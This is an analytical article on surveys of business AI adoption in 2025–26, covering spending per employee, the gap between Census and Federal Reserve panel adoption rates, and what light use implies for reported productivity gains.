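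Most firms planned to spend far less than the average. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or about $17 a month, which is too little to buy everyone a $20-a-month subscription. The top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Barrero and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold gap between leading adopters and the median firm. The gap is at least that large, because $200 is the maximum for the median firm and $2,800 is the minimum for the top tenth.

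The average and the median may also be weighted differently. The average is weighted by employment, while the statement about "more than half of respondents" seems to count each firm once. If so, higher spending at large firms explains some of the gap.

#### How a cap changes the average

Even the $2,068 is lower than the unadjusted figure, because Barrero and colleagues winsorized the data, which means they replaced the most extreme values with a less extreme one so that a few answers could not dominate the average.

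Suppose 100 firms of equal size report their spending per employee. The highest figure is $120,000 and the second highest is $20,000. Winsorizing at the 99th percentile replaces the $120,000 with $20,000. The top firm stays in the sample, but the average falls by $1,000.

Barrero and colleagues capped the real answers at the 99th percentile. Without the cap, the average for 2026 would have been $3,108, or $1,040 higher. If the top 1% of firms carry 1% of the weight, their planned spending must exceed the cap by an average of about $104,000 per employee to produce that difference.

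Some of those answers could be mistakes, such as a total entered in the wrong units, but payment records suggest that spending on this scale does occur. Ramp, a financial technology company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see what its business customers pay AI suppliers. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) uses Ramp's data and reports that figure for the top 1% of firms, which is $90,000 per employee a year. A start-up with five employees and a large computing bill could spend that much.

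Whether to use a cap depends on the purpose of the average. Barrero and colleagues multiply the capped average of $2,068 by the number of private-sector employees to estimate that American firms will spend $280 billion on AI in 2026. They note that this is close to a $285 billion estimate from Stanford University, but the agreement depends on the choice of cap, since the same calculation without one gives about $420 billion. A national total should include genuine spending by the heaviest users, even if those firms are unusual.

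#### Differences between industries

Firms in professional and business services planned to spend an average of $3,470 per employee in 2026, up 74% from the year before. Manufacturers planned to spend nearly $900, up from $672. The ratio between the two rises from about three to one to almost four to one. Because these are averages, a few heavy spenders may account for much of the professional services figure.

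Spending per employee will tend to be higher where employees use AI themselves, so the lower figure for manufacturing does not necessarily mean that AI matters less there. A factory can use one image-processing system to inspect everything it makes, while a consultancy may buy a subscription for each consultant.

### Other evidence on spending

The CFO Survey offers a check on these figures, although the Atlanta Fed helps run both surveys. Between November 2025 and January 2026, CFOs and other senior financial executives reported what their firms had invested in AI in 2025 and what they expected to invest in 2026. The median firm expected to invest $35,000 in total in 2026, compared with a mean of $8.3 million.

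One firm appears to account for much of that mean. Baslandze and colleagues report a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, of about $154 million across 700 firms. A standard deviation that large is possible only if the largest plan was at least $2.8 billion, about half of all the spending those firms planned.

The table compares spending per employee in the three sources. The Ramp figures are monthly amounts multiplied by 12.

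| Source | Typical firm, per year | Heavier spenders, per year |
|---|---|---|
| US panel, plans for 2026 | $200 or less | Top 10% plan at least $2,800 |
| CFO Survey, plans for 2026 | $357 at firms with under 500 employees, $258 at larger ones | 15% of smaller firms and 11% of larger ones plan over $2,500 |
| Ramp, payments in 2026 | About $137 | Top 1% pay about $90,000 |

The figures for typical firms are close, given how different the methods are. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and its records leave out staff time and anything firms pay for by other means. The survey answers cover more kinds of spending but depend on executives' estimates, which must be especially rough for IT support. Later payment data show much the same gap between the heaviest spenders and typical companies. In July, the top 1% spent over 600 times as much per employee as the typical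 company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026).

Adoption can also be defined as paying for AI at all. More than half of businesses did so in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses Ramp's data. This measure excludes a firm whose staff use only free chatbots, although its executive could count it as a user in the February survey.

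#### Half the money from 2% of firms

Yotzov and colleagues repeated their survey in summer 2026 and found that 2% of firms accounted for over half of all AI spending. They again put planned American spending for the year at about $2,000 per employee, or around $300 billion in total. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, notes that the per-employee figure comes from only some of the American respondents.

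The 2% figure partly reflects firm size. If every firm spent the same amount per employee, the largest employers would still account for most of the money. In the CFO Survey, mean employment is about 23 times the median, but mean planned AI spending is about 237 times the median, so size explains only part of the concentration. The per-employee figures are better evidence that a few firms use AI far more intensively than the rest.

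Barrero and colleagues interpret the rise in average spending as a sign that firms are moving from experiments to broader use, but the average depends so heavily on a few firms that it is weak evidence for this. The CFO Survey's median is stronger evidence because it rises from $2,000 in 2025 to $35,000 in 2026, and the share of firms investing rises from 59% to 85%. However, the 2026 figures are plans, and many firms were only about to invest for the first time.

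### A typical firm that uses AI

In the Canadian survey, 58% of firms reported using AI. Half of these users (29% of all firms) reported only infrequent or experimental use, so the typical user falls on the line between experimental and moderate use. Only about one user in seven described its use as significant.

The American data suggest how much such a firm might spend on AI. Among firms with fewer than 500 employees in the CFO Survey, the median planned spending for 2026 was $12,500. Excluding the 17% that planned to spend nothing, the median was a little over $20,000.

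In a follow-up survey of 183 finance chiefs, smaller firms expected to put, on average, 65% of their AI spending into subscriptions, services and training, 24% into developing or customising their own systems, and 7% into hardware. For a firm spending $20,000, that would be about $13,000, $5,000 and $1,400. About 36 subscriptions at $30 a month would use up the $13,000 in a year, leaving nothing for training or other services.

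Such a firm has bought AI tools for some of its staff but has probably not rebuilt its operations around them. This fits the finding by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, that 66% of firms use AI to augment tasks, while only 2% report reduced employment. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption is growing rapidly across the economy but that most firms do not use AI very intensively, if at all.

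Spending is an imperfect measure of use, since a firm can pay for subscriptions that nobody uses or get a lot of work done with a free chatbot. But the Canadian executives described use directly, and most of them also reported that their firms used AI lightly or not at all.

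## Why the US Census Bureau counts far fewer firms using AI

At the end of 2025, 78% of businesses in the Atlanta Fed's US panel of executives reported using AI, compared with about 18% in the Census survey. In the Census survey, 21% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later.

### How the Census survey works

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much larger than any of the executive panels. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it selects about 1.2 million businesses a year and divides them into six groups. Every two weeks it invites one group of about 200,000 to fill in an online form, so each business gets a request every 12 weeks. Taking part is voluntary. The form has 24 questions on AI and other topics, such as hiring, demand and the firm's performance.

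The Census Bureau's survey covers almost any business with at least one employee and $1,000 in receipts. It leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations, government and a few other groups. Its headline figure gives a barber with one assistant the same weight as a national supermarket chain.

Allen reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round of the Census survey at the end of 2025. The US panel's AI questions had 1,032 respondents. Sampling error could move the Census figure by about half a percentage point and the US panel's by two or three, so it cannot explain a 60-point gap.

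Only about one in ten businesses replies to the bureau's survey. The bureau groups businesses by state, industry and size (up to four employees, five to 19, and 20 or more) and gives more weight to replies from groups that respond less often. This weighting does not help if, within a group, the firms that do not reply use more AI than those that do.

### A broader question

From September 2023, the survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Its examples of AI included machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. For example, a furniture factory whose only use of AI was writing its catalogue with a chatbot should have answered no.

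On 17 November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", so the same factory should now count as using AI. The share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 18%, and the share expecting to use it within six months rose from 14% to 21%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

Some of that jump is real growth, because adoption was rising and a government shutdown had interrupted the survey for six weeks. But the old measure rose only 3.9 points in the year to September, so a few months' growth would explain about one point of the eight. The new wording must explain most of the rest. Its effect was proportionally largest in manufacturing, where the rate rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. This makes sense, since law firms and consultancies often sell writing and analysis,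 while at a factory these are office work.

The Census figure has since risen slowly, reaching 19.8% in the round that ended on 3 May 2026. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at just over 21% for the second quarter.

| Firms using AI in any business function | Winter 2025–26 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, each counted once | 18% | 19.8% |
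| All firms, weighted by employment | 32% | – |
| Fewer than 20 employees | 17% | – |
| 100 to 249 employees | – | 32% |
| 250 or more employees | 30% | 37% |

The winter figures by firm size come from Garcia Luna's (2026) Minneapolis Fed article, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Between December and May, AI use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts Census results up to 9 August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

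### What firms and their workers use AI for

The employment-weighted figure of 32% comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, in which Bonney and colleagues at the Census Bureau and the University of Maryland analyse answers to extra questions about AI. The bureau put these questions to all six groups between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. The results cover almost the same months as the February survey and more than 100 times as many American firms.

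The questions covered 15 business functions. Among firms using AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses, which helps to explain why the old question about producing goods or services missed so many users. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

The survey also asked whether workers used AI for their tasks, even if this was not part of the firm's formal operations. Workers did so in 23% of firms, or 41% when Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by employment. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). About two thirds of firms limited this use to three tasks or fewer.

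More firms reported use by workers (23%) than use by the business (18%), so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without the firm itself having adopted it. Weighted by employment, the minimum is 9%. The true shares are higher because some firms had adopted AI without any worker using it for tasks. For example, a retailer's pricing software can run on machine learning even if no worker uses an AI tool.

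In the Richmond Fed's podcast interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger, one of the paper's authors, interpreted the results to mean that firms know some of their staff use AI for emails and similar tasks but do not require it. The difference between worker use and firm use was smaller than the team had expected.

### How much firm size explains

The US panel's 78% is weighted by employment, unlike the Census survey's 18%. Weighting by employment raised the Census figure from 5% to 9% in February 2024 and from 18% to 32% in the winter of 2025–26. The proportional increase was nearly the same both times, but it added more points the second time because adoption was higher. Weighting now accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, or about a quarter.

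Weighting matters mainly because of very small firms. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with fewer than 50 make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, according to figures in Allen. These smaller firms account for 38% of the US panel's responses. Firms with 250 or more employees account for 27% of responses, although fewer than 1% of American firms are that large.

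Leaving out the smallest firms would have a similar effect to weighting, so the two effects should not be added together. According to Haltiwanger, 90% of firms have fewer than 20 employees. If 17% of those firms use AI and the overall rate is 18%, the rate among the remaining firms must be about 27%, though rounding could shift this figure by several percentage points.

Another way to test the effect of size is to apply the Census rates to the US panel's mix of firm sizes. Using the spring 2026 rates for larger firms, and plausible rates for those with fewer than 100 employees, gives an adoption rate of 26% to 31%. The US panel's rate, counting each responding firm once, was 69.4%, so the two surveys would still differ by about 40 percentage points if their samples had the same mix of firm sizes.

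Haltiwanger believes the mix of firms explains more than this. In the interview, he said that Census data for a similar mix of sizes and industries gave "very similar numbers" to the Atlanta and Richmond Fed surveys, between 50% and 70%. But he was describing larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, whereas the US panel covers most of the private economy. Yotzov and colleagues report that the panel's industry mix closely matches that of all American firms.

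In the Census data, the employment-weighted adoption rate was 60–70% even among the heaviest users, very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The US panel averaged 78%, although it also includes builders and restaurants, so its mix of firms alone seems unlikely to explain its higher rate.

### A list of technologies or a single question

The Census survey asks one general question about AI, while executives on the US panel choose from seven options. A list can remind people of uses of AI they would otherwise forget. A packing plant manager might answer no to the general question but recognise the plant's camera system under "image processing using machine learning".

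If Census respondents think of AI only as chatbots, that could explain at most 24 percentage points of the gap. In the US results, firms that used any listed technology accounted for 78% of employment, and firms that used large language models to generate text accounted for 54%. The difference comes from firms that did not tick text generation. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many of these firms would also have answered yes to a general question about AI. Some ticked visual content creation, for example, which most people would recognise as AI.

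The ONS gives firms a list very similar to the British panel's but finds about half as much adoption, which also suggests that the list is not the main explanation.

The Census count also leaves out some firms whose workers use AI. In at least 5% of firms, the person who completed the Census form knew that workers used AI but did not report it as use by the business. An executive on the US panel could have ticked text generation for the same firm. Counting every firm whose workers use AI would raise the employment-weighted Census figure from 32% to at least 41%, narrowing the gap further.

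The two-week limit in the Census question also excludes some occasional users. In a November 2025 survey of workers that Allen cites, 40.7% used generative AI for their job but only 35.2% had done so in the previous week. The effect should be smaller for firms, because a single use by any employee within the two weeks is enough for the firm to answer yes.

Allen suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use of AI because they still have the older, stricter question in mind. Memory of the old wording is unlikely to be the reason, since the bureau started with a new sample in July 2025 and each business in it had received the old question only once before the change. But people may still count only substantial use when they fill in an official form. In Canada, counting only moderate or significant use cut the adoption rate from 58% to 29%. Halving the US panel's 78% would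 give 39%, close to the employment-weighted Census figure. The Census question does not specify how much use is enough, so its results cannot confirm this explanation.

### Who fills in the form

In a footnote to the February version, Yotzov and colleagues offer a different explanation, describing the Census respondents as "typically non-executives" who "may not be informed on AI use". The footnote gives no figures on who responds, and the introduction to the March revision omits it.

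The Census Bureau's methodology document does not require respondents to hold any particular position. At a large company, the form could easily go to someone in accounts or payroll who knows little about the software other departments use. But more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and at those firms the owner probably fills in the form or works alongside the person who does. The footnote's description therefore seems unlikely to fit most of the businesses surveyed for the 18% figure.

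Respondents can also answer that they do not know, and about 10–11% did so at the end of 2025. Even if all of their firms used AI, the Census figure would rise only to 29%. Leaving them out would raise it to about 20%. Allen concludes that lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason for the gap. But these calculations do not account for respondents who wrongly believe that their firm does not use AI.

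Uninformed respondents are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because the two surveys also disagree about smaller firms, where it is easier to know what everyone does. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 27.4% of the US panel's responses. Even if all of them used AI, the panel's smaller firms would have to average 58% to produce its unweighted rate of 69.4%. In the Census data, the rate is only 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and under 20% for the smallest firms.

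Census respondents have also become better at predicting AI use. According to TechInformed's account of the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The recent accuracy suggests that respondents know something about their firms' plans, although people who overlook the same tools in both the forecast and the later report would also appear accurate.

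The best evidence for the authors' view comes from a survey of American workers, in which about 41% said they used generative AI for their job in November 2025. According to Census respondents, the firms whose workers used AI employed 41% of the workforce. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody did elsewhere, which is not believable. The survey of workers includes government employees and the self-employed, but this difference is too small to reconcile the two figures. Many Census respondents must be unaware of their colleagues' AI use or think it not worth reporting.

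Executives probably miss some AI use as well. The firms that reported generating text with AI employ 54% of the workforce. If workers used generative AI only at those firms, about three quarters of the staff there would have to use it, which seems unlikely for most firms.

Allen doubts that unapproved use by employees still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives already report high adoption. That argument works for the US panel, but it does not show that the people who answer the Census survey know about unapproved use or count it.

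### Who agrees to take part

Both surveys are voluntary. About one business in ten answers the Census survey. Perhaps a fifth of the people recruiters reach for the US panel appear in any given month's results, because some refuse to join and others join but miss months.

The Federal Reserve panel's figure will be too high if firms that use AI are more willing to join the panel. But this would explain the whole difference between 32% and 78% only if firms using AI were more than seven times as likely as other firms to take part in the US panel, after allowing for any difference in how likely the two groups are to answer the Census survey. A gap that large is hard to believe, because the panel recruits executives to report on sales, prices and employment.

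A smaller bias is quite plausible. If the fairest comparison is between firms whose workers use AI in the Census data (41%) and firms that use large language models in the US panel (54%), AI users would need to be only about 1.7 times as likely as non-users to take part in the panel to explain the gap. Well-managed firms may be quicker to adopt AI and more willing to answer a central bank's questions, which could produce a bias of that size.

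The US panel's figure may also be too high because executives feel pressure to report AI use, as Allen suggests, or because they have just answered a question about their own use. Census respondents are in a somewhat different position, since the form goes to businesses of all kinds and may not reach a senior leader.

### Adding up the gap

The table uses the published figures to divide the 60 points into steps. The steps are illustrative, because the explanations overlap and no experiment has tested them separately.

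| From | To | Points | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, Census, each firm counted once | 32%, Census, weighted by employment | 14 | Larger firms use AI more |
| 32%, Census, use by the business | 41%, Census, use by workers | 9 | Respondents do not count some staff use as the firm's |
| 41%, Census, use by workers | 54%, US panel, text generation | 13 | Who answers, which firms take part and what counts as use |
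| 54%, US panel, text generation | 78%, US panel, any listed technology | 24 | Partly the list of technologies |

The first two steps compare Census figures with each other, so the explanations for those 23 points are fairly secure. The explanation for the remaining 37 points is less certain. The list could account for up to 24 of them, but the British evidence suggests it accounts for far fewer. Between a fifth and three fifths of the total gap probably comes from who answers, which firms take part and how they interpret "use", but the available data don't show how much each contributes.

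Neither figure therefore corrects the other. Allen recommends the Census survey for estimating the percentage of American businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the US panel's 78% as a good upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work. His recommendation is sound if adoption means use that the business recognises as its own. If it means any use by staff, the survey's 18% is clearly too low, since the same respondents reported use by workers in 23% of firms.

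### McKinsey and the finance chiefs

McKinsey's estimate for 2025 is higher still, at 88% of organisations. McKinsey counted organisations that use AI in at least one business function, and the Census Bureau now asks about almost exactly the same thing. The wording can therefore explain very little of the difference between 88% and 18%. Most of it must come from which organisations McKinsey surveyed and who answered for them. The 88% is a poor estimate for American business as a whole, because McKinsey used a paid internet survey, while the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses.

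McKinsey's 88% is less than three times as high as the employment-weighted Census figure for the winter of 2025–26. In a footnote to their February paper, Yotzov and colleagues report an almost tenfold difference because they use a Census figure of around 9% from 2024, when the survey still asked the narrower question.

The CFO Survey of American financial executives is a more useful comparison because it reached people similar to those in the US panel at about the same time. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly 750 responses to the survey. Of these, 603 came from its regular panel and 145 from a professional association of financial executives, companies connected with the Nasdaq stock exchange, and Duke University alumni.

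Haltiwanger reports that about 58% of these firms had invested in AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues explain in *AI, productivity, and work* that "investment" includes a subscription to ChatGPT. A firm whose staff used only free tools would not count as having invested, but it could count as a user in the US panel.

| Estimate for the United States, late 2025 | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
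| US panel, weighted by employment | Any listed AI technology | 78% |
| US panel, each responding firm counted once | Any listed AI technology | 69% |
| Survey of financial executives | Any spending on AI | about 58% |
| Census survey, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Census survey, each firm counted once | AI in any business function | 18% |

The financial executives' firms had a median of 118 employees, much like those in the US panel, and the 58% also counts each responding firm once, so it is best compared with the panel's 69%. The 11-point difference is modest and could easily come from free tools.

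Both surveys of executives give rates of AI use about twice as high as the Census figures imply for firms of similar size. Executives may know about AI use that other respondents miss, or both surveys may attract the same unusual firms. The Atlanta Fed helps run both surveys, and finance and information technology are among the most common industries in the financial executives' survey, so the two surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated samples.

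### The same gap in Britain

British surveys show a similar gap. The British panel's figure of 71% is about twice the ONS figure of 35%, while the higher of the two employment-weighted American figures is 2.4 times the lower. This suggests that the American gap is not simply due to a fault in the Census survey.

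## The repeat survey of summer 2026

Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey every six months. Their June 2026 slides scheduled the second round for May to July and listed four new countries: Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. Nearly 9,000 executives answered that summer, from the original four countries and all the new ones except South Korea.

| | November 2025 to January 2026 | Summer 2026 |
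|---|---|---|
| Executives answering | nearly 6,000 | nearly 9,000 |
| Countries | 4 | 7 |
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Executives using AI | 72% | 80% |
| Average weekly use, all executives | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Average weekly use, executives who use AI | 2.1 hours | 2.6 hours |

The last row is calculated from the two rows above it. It assumes that the 80% of executives who "regularly" used AI in the summer are those who reported any use in a typical week, which is what "regularly" meant in the first survey.

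In Britain during 2025, executives' average hours using AI rose mostly because more of them started using it. Most of the increase in 2026 came from more hours per user. If users had still averaged 2.1 hours a week, the rise in the share using AI from 72% to 80% would have lifted the overall average only to about 1.7 hours.

The share of fairly heavy users must therefore have grown a lot. Suppose the repeat survey offered the same four answers, and each was counted as the same number of hours as before. The average could have reached 2.1 hours if the share using AI for more than five hours a week rose from 7% to about 16% and the one-to-five-hour group didn't change. It could also have done so if the one-to-five-hour group doubled from 24% to 48% and the over-five-hour group didn't change. Across the range between these cases, 40% to 55% of executives would use AI for more than an hour a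 week, up from 31%. The typical executive would use it for about an hour, still well below the average.

### How the new countries affect the comparison

The abstract reports averages for all seven countries together, but not for the original four separately. This makes the two headline figures hard to compare, because adding countries can change the average even if no firm changes its use of AI.

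Suppose the original four countries had again supplied 6,000 answers and their adoption rate had stayed at 69%. If the other 3,000 answers came from countries where 84% of firms used AI, the new average would be

(6,000 × 69% + 3,000 × 84%) ÷ 9,000 = 74%

Reported adoption would have risen by five points even if no more firms had started using AI. If adoption in the new countries had been 54%, the reported figure would have fallen to 64%.

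The mix of responses from the original four countries also affects the average, because the first survey weighted each country by its number of responses. If the US panel had supplied twice as many responses and the German panel half as many, the first survey's average would have been 71% instead of 69%. At the old adoption rates, the four-country average could have reached 78% only if every response had come from the United States, where adoption was already 78%.

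This table reverses the same arithmetic to calculate adoption in the original four countries from the published 78%. It again assumes that they supplied two thirds of the answers and that the authors weighted countries by responses.

| If adoption in the three new countries averaged | Adoption in the original four must have been |
|---|---|
| 58% | 88% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 84% | 75% |
| 96% | 69% |

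Adoption very likely rose in the original four countries. If it had not, 96% of firms in Canada, Mexico and South Africa would have to use AI. In December 2025 the Bank of Canada's survey found that 58% of Canadian firms used AI in producing goods or services. That question was narrower, and adoption will have grown since, but the result gives no reason to expect Canada to be far ahead of the United States.

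The addition of new countries probably doesn't explain the rise in hours either. If executives in the original four countries still averaged 1.5 hours, those in the new ones would have to average about 3.3, almost twice the American figure in the first survey. So both adoption and hours almost certainly rose in the original four. The size of the increase is much less certain, and it could be larger than the published figures if the new countries use less AI.

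Two American surveys of other respondents also found growth over these months. The share of employees who use AI daily in Gallup's survey and the adoption rate in the Census survey each rose by about three percentage points. These increases do not confirm the nine-point rise among executives' firms, but they are in the same direction, and neither resulted from adding countries to the survey.

### The three-year forecast

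In the first survey, 75% of firms expected to use AI within three years. About seven months later, 78% already did.

The three new countries could account for this only if their adoption rate was very high. The table shows that they would have had to average 84% or more for the original four to be at or below 75%. So adoption among the firms whose executives made the forecast very probably passed the forecast level more than two years early.

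If the question's ambiguous wording caused the miss, we can infer little about executives' foresight from it. Either way, the 75% figure was a poor guide to adoption even half a year ahead. Respondents to the Census survey did better, at least over six months. Their forecast from late 2025 was almost exactly right.

The low adoption forecast matters for the paper's other forecasts because Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are well placed to predict AI's effects at their own firms. Whether a firm will use AI at all should be one of the easier things to predict, since it depends largely on the firm's own decisions. The effect on sales or staff numbers also depends on customers, competitors and how good the technology becomes. But the low adoption forecast alone doesn't justify raising the productivity forecast, because a firm that starts using AI sooner than it expected may still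 gain less from it than it hoped.

With 78% of firms already using AI, the adoption rate has little room to rise. Hours of use have no such limit, so they will probably be more informative in future rounds, although the survey will miss some growth because its top answer is open-ended.

### Does light use explain the small effects?

In the first survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. One plausible explanation is that firms were hardly using it. The ONS similarly notes that the average British adopter uses only about 1.6 AI technologies, which "would imply relatively limited transformative impacts to date".

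If this explanation is right, reported gains should grow as use grows, and they did. The average gain was 0.29% over three years in the first survey and 0.2% a year in the second, which adds up to about 0.6% over three years, or roughly twice as much. Because the 0.2% is rounded, the three-year total could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.75%. Executives' average hours of use rose by about 40% between the surveys, so the reported gain grew faster than use.

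#### What the productivity figure measures

The average gain of 0.29% is calculated from multiple-choice answers, not from executives' own percentage estimates. Executives chose between answers such as a small or large positive impact on sales per employee. According to the June slides, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small impact as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, with negative values for negative impacts. If 11% of executives report an effect and all of them choose "small positive", the average is 0.275%, very close to the published figure.

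The average therefore depends mainly on how many executives noticed a gain. On the same scale, an average of 0.6% would require about 24% of them to report a small positive effect, or fewer if some reported large ones. An executive who believes that AI has raised productivity by half a percent must choose between "no impact" and an answer that is counted as five times that gain. The 89% who reported no impact could easily include many whose firms had small gains.

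A gain of that size would also be hard for an executive to notice. Heaton illustrates a 0.5% gain with a team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles one more because of AI. Normal changes in demand would usually hide the difference.

#### How much light use can explain

The overall productivity gain is roughly the share of working time that involves AI multiplied by the gain during that time. Executives' hours can stand in for everyone's in this estimate, since American workers reported similar hours on average.

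An average of 1.5 hours is just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Total output per worker would rise by about 0.9% if people got 25% more done while using AI, and by nearly 4% if they got twice as much done. The reported total gain of 0.29% implies that people got about 8% more done during the hours they used AI. By the summer, with 2.1 hours of use and a total gain of 0.6%, they got about 11% more done during those hours.

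Light use limits the possible effect, but it does not fully explain why executives reported such a small one. The paper cites several studies that found large gains on particular tasks, and even at 1.5 hours a week, such gains should have produced more than 0.29%. One possible reason is that saved time does not always lead to more sales. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may check it more carefully, start on something less urgent or go home, and the firm's sales per employee stay the same.

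#### What the two surveys can show together

Use and reported gains both rose, as the light-use argument predicts, but other explanations predict this too. AI models improved between the surveys, so an hour of use may have become more valuable. Firms may also have needed time to learn where AI helps, so some of the 2026 gains may have come from tools they adopted in 2025. The added countries also affect the average gain, as they do adoption.

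The same people also report both numbers. An executive who has started using a chatbot every day may become more enthusiastic and credit AI for growth that had other causes. Use and reported gains would then rise together even if actual productivity had not changed.

The first survey covered roughly the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, and the second covered mid-2023 to mid-2026, so they overlap by around two and a half years. AI can have added little to productivity in the months that dropped out, since ChatGPT had only just appeared. Taken literally, the answers therefore imply that AI raised productivity by about 0.3% in the latest seven months, or roughly 0.5% a year, which is close to the pace executives forecast in the first survey (1.4% over three years). But executives may instead have judged AI's contribution over much the same period more generously the second time.

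The British panel's estimate has also risen, to around 0.5% over three years, and is not affected by added countries. Heaton reports that the Bank of England used this estimate to calculate that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024, a rise the Bank calls modest. Heaton adds that productivity has not risen sharply in the sector best placed to benefit. This counts somewhat against the argument that light use is the main thing holding back productivity, because if it were, the heaviest users should be the first to show clear gains.

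In the first survey, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years. By the summer they expected almost no net effect, even though they were using AI more. More than 40% of firms expected AI to change their staff numbers, but the expected increases and cuts roughly cancelled out. The change in the forecast may be partly due to the countries added to the survey, where executives may be more optimistic about jobs.

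#### Other surveys find larger gains

How researchers ask about productivity can affect the reported gains more than how much firms use AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026) covers an official survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, 52% of which used AI. Almost 60% of those using AI said it had increased worker productivity. That is about 31% of all the businesses surveyed, compared with at most 11% in the February survey.

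The two surveys agree on employment. Nearly 90% of New Zealand's AI users reported no change in staff numbers, as did more than 90% of firms in the February survey. This suggests that the answers on productivity differ more because of the questions than because of New Zealand's firms. Executives asked about "worker productivity" may think about whether staff get through their tasks faster, whereas the February survey asked about sales per employee.

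American finance chiefs also reported much larger gains in the CFO Survey. Its *AI Survey Appendix* gives an average labour productivity gain from AI investment of 1.8% in 2025 and an expected 3.0% in 2026. The February survey's average works out at about 0.1% a year. The February respondents include Europeans and Australians, but country differences are unlikely to explain a nearly twentyfold gap between two groups of mostly senior finance staff.

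These estimates are so far apart that the level of any one of them deserves little trust. National statistics are a useful check because they do not depend on executives' opinions. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, find that AI's effects on total American productivity growth still appear small. They attribute the recent pickup in growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. This supports the view that the gains from AI so far have been modest, but it does not support any particular explanation of why.

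A better test of the light-use argument would compare firms with each other, rather than over time, to see whether those that use AI more also gain more. In the first survey, American executives, who used AI the most, expected it to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, compared with the overall average of 1.4%. This is a hint of such a link at the country level, but it is only a forecast, and American executives may simply be more optimistic. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often firms use it and its impact on productivity. Answers on all three from the same firms would show whether heavy users report larger gains, and company accounts could then show whether their sales per employee had also grown faster.
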